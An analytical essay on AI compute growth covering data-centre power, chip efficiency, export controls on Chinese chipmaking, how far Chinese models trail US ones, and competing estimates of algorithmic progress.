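OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI converted it into computing power, counted in H100s:

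| End of year | Power | Equivalent in H100s | H100s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 | 890,000 |

Electrical power grew 3.1-fold a year and computing power 4.1-fold, so chips did about 1.34 times as much per watt each year. On a logarithmic scale, this efficiency gain accounts for a fifth of the growth in computing power. The efficiency figures come from chip specifications, not measurements at OpenAI, but Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a similar rate for earlier chips.

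New manufacturing processes account for a good part of the recent growth in operations per watt. By TSMC's figures, the steps from 5 nm to 2 nm cut a circuit's power at the same speed to slightly less than half in five and a half years. That is an efficiency gain of about 14% a year, which would be 45% of the recent growth if the same saving applied to whole AI chips. Shrinking the transistors explains less than half of the saving. Logic became 1.9 times denser, which at constant voltage cuts the energy per switching event by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4, while the total saving was a factor of 2.1. The new transistor shape and other improvements supplied the remaining factor of 1.5.

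Density therefore accounts for around 20% of the growth in operations per watt, about the same as its maximum share of the growth in operations per dollar. Rising wafer prices may have offset much of the gain per dollar, but the energy saving doesn't depend on what TSMC charges. A data center owner short of power would pay more per transistor for a 2 nm chip, because it could run more computation on the same power connection.

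More spending can still help. An owner can replace old chips early, or buy more chips and run each at a lower voltage and speed, which uses less energy per operation. The owner can also pay more for electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so a company that can raise the $38 billion can afford very expensive power.

Too few power stations and grid connections are ready in time. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Anthropic's data centre partner has dealt with this by leasing 1.43 gigawatts at five sites from several developers that already had access to power. AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each doubling of computing needs as much new power as the industry already uses, less whatever better efficiency saves.

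### A forecast that memory would stop the growth

In 2023, Sarah Constantin argued in Asterisk that buying more chips would soon stop helping because memory was too slow. A chip has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and memory speed had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while calculation speed had grown 90,000-fold. The best training runs of that period kept their chips calculating 60% of the time. If slow memory caused all the idle time, a six-month run would have spent about two and a half months waiting for data.

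Suppose developers would accept twice that wait but no more, and memory kept improving at the same slow rate. Constantin concluded that the compute of a training run could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. These limits are roughly the growth of memory speed itself, since 30-fold in 20 years compounds to about 3-fold in seven years and 18-fold in 17. (Letting the wait double should, on the face of it, double both limits, but this makes little difference to what followed.)

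The largest training runs passed the limit for 2030 within about a year. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4, trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the largest models of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶, or 15 times as many. OpenAI's total computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, though it uses much of that to run models rather than train them. Constantin wrote that a world limited by memory might get GPT-5 in 2040, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

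Each GPU in a training run has its own memory, so a developer who buys ten times as many GPUs also gets ten times as much total memory speed. The failed premise was that all the chips share one memory whose speed stays the same as more chips are added. Constantin is right that more training data means more trips to memory, but those trips are spread over more chips, each handling only its own part of the work. A chip can also use each number it fetches for many calculations, so memory traffic need not grow as fast as the arithmetic.

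She knew about HBM, which is much faster than ordinary memory because it has many more connections to the processor. But heat and price made her doubt that it could solve the problem. It cost $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM. Developers paid anyway, so memory now makes up almost two thirds of component costs.

Constantin's concern had some basis. Chips in a large cluster have to exchange data with each other, and adding more chips makes this harder. If leading runs now use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, as Dan Fu says, that is a third of the 60% they used in 2023. But growth of 5-fold a year makes up that loss in eight months. Constantin also acknowledged that she could be wrong, and wrote that training compute might grow a hundredfold to a thousandfold by 2030 if better software or hardware eased the memory bottleneck by a factor of ten or more.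 That range is much closer to what has happened.

Slow memory has not yet held back AI systems in use either, although it should affect running a finished model more than training it, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every piece of text it produces. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold.

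### Chip revenue pays for better chips

Chip makers pay for research out of what their customers spend, so price-performance depends on spending. Splitting growth into the two ignores this link. AI spending funds a growing share of the research that keeps transistor density rising. If AI companies stopped increasing their budgets, research budgets might stop increasing too, and hardware gains could shrink to almost nothing. In that case, the 1.4-fold growth projected in *Slowdown After 2028* for the period after 2030 would be too optimistic.

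Chip density depends on rising research spending, but its growth would slow rather than nearly stop if spending levelled off. Bloom and his co-authors found an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to double density. That rise was spread over about 21 doublings, so each one took about 14% more researchers than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. The density of a typical mixed chip now doubles every nine and a half years. The next doubling would take about eleven, and growth would fall from 8% a year to a little under 7%. The true effect is probably larger, since density growth has slowed even though funding kept rising, which suggests that research has become harder than the old trend implies. A collapse in AI spending would also slow progress more than a plateau would, because TSMC now depends on AI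 for much of its revenue.

Other customers could cover some of the cost of developing new chip processes. Sales of phones and ordinary computers paid for this work for decades before AI companies bought many chips, although each new process now costs more. Engineers are already using money from the present boom to work on the chips of the early 2030s, so if budgets flattened in 2029, chip density might not be affected until the mid-2030s.

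AI spending soared between 2020 and 2025 while transistor density grew far more slowly than before, so there is little sign that more money quickly increases density. Either the research takes longer than five years to produce results, or physical difficulties matter more than funding. If physical difficulties matter more, a plateau in spending would slow density growth less than the objection implies, because the extra money was adding little.

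Chip design looks more exposed to a plateau because it takes less time than developing a new process and depends on the income of companies like Nvidia, which earns most of its money from AI. A plateau would also push Nvidia to lower its prices. That would give customers a one-time gain in price-performance but shrink the margin that pays for Nvidia's engineers. Density accounts for at most a fifth of current gains in price-performance, so AI developers would probably notice weaker chip designs some years before they noticed a further slowdown in density.

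## Chinese AI developers without leading-edge chips

US export controls have created the nearest thing to a real density freeze. Chinese factories cannot buy the machines that print the finest transistors, and Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, yet Chinese AI models trail American ones by only about four to eight months. This is limited evidence that AI can do without denser chips, because Chinese developers also have much less money for computing and can learn from American models that better chips helped to produce.

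### What the controls cut off

The US government put Huawei, China's leading supplier of AI chips, on a trade blacklist in 2019. This cut the company off from many American technologies and restricted its use of foreign contract manufacturers, according to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*. In October 2022, the US added controls on chipmaking equipment and on the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). By November 2026, the controls also covered some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies, according to Chen's (2026) article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

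The extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the most important missing equipment for density. Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern, and EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines. Without EUV, a factory has to print its finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and causes more faults. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, was making 7 nm phone chips for Huawei by 2023. In 2026 it makes Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, on a newer process called N+3, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) still classes as 7 nm.

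If N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm process, SMIC is roughly eight years behind. The density gap is much smaller than the 16-fold difference that eight years of Moore's law would produce, because density has grown so slowly. Based on figures for its processes, TSMC fits about 1.75 times as much logic into the same area at 5 nm as at 7 nm, and about 3.4 times as much at 2 nm. Nvidia's H100 is a 5 nm chip, so a Chinese designer would have the modest handicap of fitting a little over half as much logic into the same area of silicon.

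The shortage of chips is more serious. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware expects this to fall short of demand. Even if each chip were as fast as an H100, the year's output would provide only half the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2 site. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

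A lack of wafers doesn't fully explain the shortage. SMIC plans a fivefold increase in its 7 nm and 5 nm production, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. At 20,000 a month, the wafers would have room for more than 14 million H100-sized chips a year, and Huawei's target is about 5% of that. Phones and other products use some of the wafers, and one Ascend may contain several pieces of silicon. Tom's Hardware also reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. The controls are harsher than a pure density freeze in this respect, because a freeze would let factories keep making existing chips in any quantity.

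### Larger systems from weaker chips

Huawei compensates by using more chips, joined into "super-nodes" by links fast enough for them to work closely together. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that this lets domestic chips match the computing capacity of systems built from advanced Nvidia chips, and that customers have deployed over 1,000 super-nodes built with the older Ascend 910C.

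Huawei has developed its own connection standard, UnifiedBus, to handle the extra data that so many chips exchange. It lets processors in a cluster treat their separate memories as one. Peddie counts eleven UnifiedBus chips in the September announcement, along with a design for connecting a million processors.

Matching Nvidia's operations per second by using more chips takes more electricity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese chip does a third as many operations as an Nvidia chip and draws two thirds as much power. A system with three times as many chips would then match Nvidia's on operations but use twice the power, before counting the extra network equipment. The difference in power use grows if the chips fall further behind. Operations per watt in OpenAI's data centres rose about 1.34-fold a year, so chips three years behind that trend would need about 2.4 times as much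 electricity for the same work. An owner with plenty of power and few good chips might accept that.

Huawei can also adopt design improvements that Nvidia made years ago, such as shorter number formats, which supplied much of Nvidia's past gain. Huawei's 950PR is the only Chinese AI processor that supports the 8-bit format FP8, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's individual chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The next Ascend, the 960, should double performance and is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

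### Huawei's tau scaling law

In a May 2026 speech, He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed a replacement for Moore's law. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) describes slower scaling and restricted access to lithography machines as the background to the speech. τ (tau) is a time constant, which measures how long a signal takes to settle. In a simple wire, it is proportional to resistance times capacitance. Both grow with the wire's length, so halving the length cuts the delay to about a quarter.

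Huawei (2026) argues that engineers should aim to shorten such delays instead of relying on smaller transistors. They can do so in the transistors and their wiring, in the layout of circuits, in the flow of data across a chip, and in the connections between chips. The main new technique is LogicFolding, a circuit layout that shortens the most time-critical wires and, Huawei says, also fits in more transistors. The announcement mixes products that exist with plans:

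| What Huawei says | Status |
|---|---|
| It has made 381 kinds of chip based on the law | In mass production over the previous six years |
| Kirin phone chips will be the first to use LogicFolding | Planned for autumn 2026 |
| High-end chips will be as dense as those from a 1.4 nm process | Expected by 2031 |

The 381 chips are weak evidence for the law, because Huawei designed them before presenting it and, by its own account, none used LogicFolding. The wait is longer for AI chips. City News Service says the Ascend 970 and 980, due in 2028 and 2029, will have a new "Tao" architecture, apparently named after tau. Huawei gave no independent performance data for any of this when it announced the law.

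Huawei's 2031 target is ambitious. Starting from TSMC's 7 nm density, Huawei would have to make its logic about four times denser in five years, or 32% denser each year. TSMC, which had EUV machines, managed about 13% a year between its 5 nm and 2 nm processes. It plans to have its own 1.4 nm process in production by 2028, so Huawei would be three years behind even if it met its target.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, finds "little new here". He Hui of the research firm Omdia, quoted by TechCentral, calls the approach a credible way to get more performance without the best lithography. Both may be right, since engineers have long known that shorter wires are faster. Huawei's target also shows that the company still expects to need greater density, but it is looking for another way to achieve it. He Tingbo acknowledged that Huawei's chips had entered a "saturation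 stage" after the Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry* (2026).

### How far Chinese models trail

Many measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM series, so these measurements are a reasonable proxy for comparing Chinese models with American ones.

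| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open against closed models, many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese against US models, many benchmarks, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

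The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model and measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors the open model. If Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these data support.

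The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished, and found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's unpublished programming test and 32% to 71% on hard cybersecurity problems. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, and those who are behind do so more.

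*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when it came out. The headline estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag in the network attack. That gap is still smaller than the six to ten months the institute measured for most of 2025.

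A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability when the leaders have just jumped ahead. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 browser vulnerabilities, those American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

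As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. They don't show how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which depends on future chips and budgets. Still, the best Chinese models are useful outside tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

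### Which models used Chinese chips

A Chinese company may have trained its model on Nvidia chips, in which case the model's success is little evidence that developers can do without them. Around the end of 2024, Nvidia still supplied most of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's share of that market is zero, but the chips it had already sold still work.

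Claims of training on domestic hardware became common in 2026, with varying support:

| Model | Reported training hardware | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | Huawei Ascend only | Z.ai's statement, for an image model |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Huawei Ascend only | Second-hand report |
| 1.6-trillion-parameter model (Meituan) | About 50,000 domestic chips | Company statement that analysts have questioned |
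| DeepSeek V4 | Some use of Ascend | Extent unclear |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Specific, from two minor outlets |

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* reports the claim for GLM-Image. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes the one for GLM-5 to Reuters. Tech Buzz China describes Meituan's disclosure, and its later article, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, asks whether such a training run is technically plausible.

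Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open-weight model yet trained entirely on domestic hardware. It has 285 billion parameters, but GLM-5 is also open-weight and has 744 billion. Probably either Faisal overlooked GLM-5 or GLM-5 was not trained entirely on domestic hardware. According to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026), China Telecom's researchers had to redesign their model to suit the 910C. This suggests that switching hardware takes real engineering work.

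*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) reported that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips, so much of that work still ran on other hardware, presumably Nvidia's. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier and already happens at scale. Z.ai says it serves GLM-5.3-Flash from more than 100,000 domestic chips at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips, according to *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* (Global Times).

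### Why the small lag is weak evidence about density

The lag looks especially small given the difference in budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. That gap is in dollars, so it would exist even if everyone bought the same chips. Training compute for individual models differs by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the second figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower, with about an eleventh of the training compute by these estimates.

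If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, as in Korinek's round numbers, a model four months behind the leader has a little under half the leader's effective compute, and one eight months behind has about a fifth. A tenfold gap in budgets has thus become a two- to fivefold gap in effective compute. The Chinese developers must therefore be making up a factor of roughly two to five, which could come from better use of limited hardware or from copying.

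The most direct form of copying is distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI thinks the patchy evidence suggests that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is about the size of the factor to be explained. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's skill to smaller models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's poor results on cyberattacks, since a model can copy common skills without acquiring the hardest ones.

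Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and from knowing that something works. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that this favours the followers very much, because the leaders can copy them in return and have more compute for experiments. A follower also needs perhaps three months to train its version, while the leader keeps advancing, so a lag of four months is close to the shortest that this kind of imitation allows.

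Smuggled chips and rented computing power further weaken the test. A Chinese developer that trains on Nvidia chips abroad is not limited by the density freeze, regardless of what factories in China can make. Epoch AI mentions both smuggling and renting but gives no quantities. The US government's decision to regulate overseas data centres suggests that Chinese developers rent a large amount of computing power.

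These complications all make Chinese developers look less dependent on good chips than they are. Their smaller budgets and the shortage of domestic chips have the opposite effect, because a developer that lost only density would still have the money to buy more silicon and the factories to make it. Chinese developers do show that a company can stay within a year of the frontier with far less computing power than the leaders, as long as there are leaders to follow. If density stopped improving everywhere, American developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy, but they would have bigger budgets and better factories than Chinese developers have now.

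## How far better algorithms can replace computing power

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result several-fold a year, which is much faster than chips improve. But to make up for chips that stopped improving, algorithms would have to improve faster than they do now. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year (3 × 1.49) to offset the loss of the entire 49% annual gain in price-performance, or 3.24-fold (3 × 1.08) to offset the loss of only the 8% a year that comes from transistor density.

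The increase in algorithmic progress needed to replace gains from transistor density is far smaller than the uncertainty about the current rate of progress, which could be from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The bigger problem is that part of the measured progress seems to depend on growth in computing power.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. The same study cites a review of older fields such as chess and Go, where better algorithms had brought gains 50% to 100% as large as those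 from hardware.

The estimated pace of algorithmic progress can change by a factor of about ten depending on the performance target chosen. As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, growth in compute soon brings early designs up to an easy target, which makes algorithms look unimportant. With a hard target, algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided picking a single target by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for the loss:

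loss = floor + P/N^a + Q/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the floor is the error that no model can avoid. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, at a constant rate, and fitted that rate to the data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to 3.

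Extending the trend over the years since 2014 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, algorithms would then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a model with as much compute as developers use today, so no one knows how well the methods of that time would have used it.

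### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that only the compute differed. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model, and at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

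e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The range is enormous, from 1-fold to 50-fold, because k comes from only twelve models in three families. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. If compute helps less, algorithms must have done more to produce the same improvement.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

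A comparison of two Chinese models supports a rate in that range. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a 40-fold reduction a year. But the full set of results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is very noisy, with a rate of 2-fold a year at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. The paper's overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

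MIRI measured how fast followers catch up, and followers, such as the Chinese developers, can learn from models that already exist. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and many use extra compute to think before they answer, which training compute doesn't include. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of what leading developers could do without better chips, since they would need new capabilities rather than ways to reproduce old ones with less compute.

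Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews these estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year. But it notes that at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are not very different. It also raises an objection to the 2024 estimate, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

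| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Many tests, leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Matching an older model, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

None of these methods cleanly separates better algorithms from better training data.

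### Separating algorithms from hardware in falling prices

Prices are another kind of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated how the cost of running a model through a set of test questions changed between April 2024 and late 2025 for a given score. The cost of the whole test matters because a model with a lower price per word can still cost more if its answers are much longer. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

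That fall has three causes: cheaper hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any cloud company can run these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. They then divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3-fold a year from algorithms. On a log scale, algorithms account for between 48% and 68% of the total price decline.

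This is the cleanest separation of the two sources, but it applies only to running models, not to training them. The rate also varied widely around the average. On one science test, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Cheap models may also be good partly because larger models helped train them, so the 3-fold gain could depend on somebody continuing to build large models.

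Despite these savings, the cost of running a typical new model through the same tests stayed flat or rose, because developers were building larger models that reasoned at greater length. They have used better algorithms along with more compute rather than in place of it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the training estimates so far assume that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every model size, so a method that halves the compute for a small model should also halve it for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that attributed 88% of a 3,360-fold gain to two innovations, tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvement.

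The researchers first removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time. Most of these had saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the move to the transformer itself, gave a predicted efficiency 21.7 times that of its predecessor, the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the transformer's gain there is 352-fold. Balancing model size and data better adds a further 3.7-fold gain. At a very small scale, about 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithms of the past decade might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

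Measured algorithmic efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so their efficiency doesn't grow by that measure.

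If computing power stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they already have, including the transformer's present advantage. A new design would still bring whatever gain it offers at today's large scale. Developers would lose only the additional gains that come from using existing methods on ever bigger computers. How much of current progress comes from those additional gains depends on how well the 2012–2023 results describe the present.

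One reason for caution is that the largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so extending the LSTM results to 2023 compute budgets means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Even if the measured difference in slope is off by 25%, the two main innovations still account for most of the gain, but the difference could disappear or widen at larger scales. The experiments also leave out reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

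### The compute needed to find improvements

Developers also need computing power to discover better algorithms. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a small experiment may miss an idea that works only at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good only at small scale. Other ideas need a large model. For example, teaching a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have achieved nothing.

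Researchers might be able to make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline specification gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make it easy to replace experiments with researchers. Their other specification gave an elasticity near zero, which would make extra researchers almost no use without extra compute.

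The specifications differ in what they count as an experiment. The one that gives zero accounts for the size of the leading models. If an informative experiment has to be nearly as large as those models, a laboratory with ten times the compute may still run no more experiments than before. This assumption seems realistic for some research, such as choosing how to train the next flagship model, but too strict for much else. The data cannot settle which specification is better, because four companies over eleven years provide at most 44 yearly observations, and fewer in practice since Anthropic and DeepSeek are less than eleven years old.

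Other models mostly avoid the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the compute used for experiments, though it acknowledges that a shortage could hold back progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does include it as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, training compute and inference compute.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

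If algorithms improve through experiments that require compute, a slowdown in compute should slow AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base a forecast on this idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

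Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much it helps to run more experiments. If λ is below 1, simultaneous experiments partly duplicate each other.

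The first equation implies that

growth of horizon = θ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth is measured in logarithms and θ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The second equation determines the growth of A. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

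growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiments and training each take a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of horizon = θ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate θ at 0.454, so with unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Together with their figures for past growth, this estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a confidence interval from 2 to 37.

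The answer depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. Under that assumption, if compute stopped growing and β were 1, algorithms would improve by the same absolute amount each year. They would become 7 times as efficient in five years, compared with 525 times at the old rate, and the horizon would grow only 2.5-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by contrast, algorithms improve with time regardless of compute. Capability would still rise by 0.3 units a year, and by the study's conversion the horizon would grow about 250-fold over the same five years.

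Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues included both labour and compute as research inputs, and found that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of about two thirds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws on the same earlier work but gives roughly that weight to compute. The cut is between 42% and 47% with either weighting, because training compute also contributes directly to the horizon and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

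### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. If θ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. They gave each combination of family and test its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. It explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R²). Correcting for some models having too little training data for their size raised this to 94.9%.

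The fit is good, but it supports only the first equation. It shows that more compute lengthens the horizon in a regular way when algorithms stay the same. It cannot show that experimental compute improves algorithms, which is the disputed part. In addition, most of the horizons were estimated from other tests, and the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

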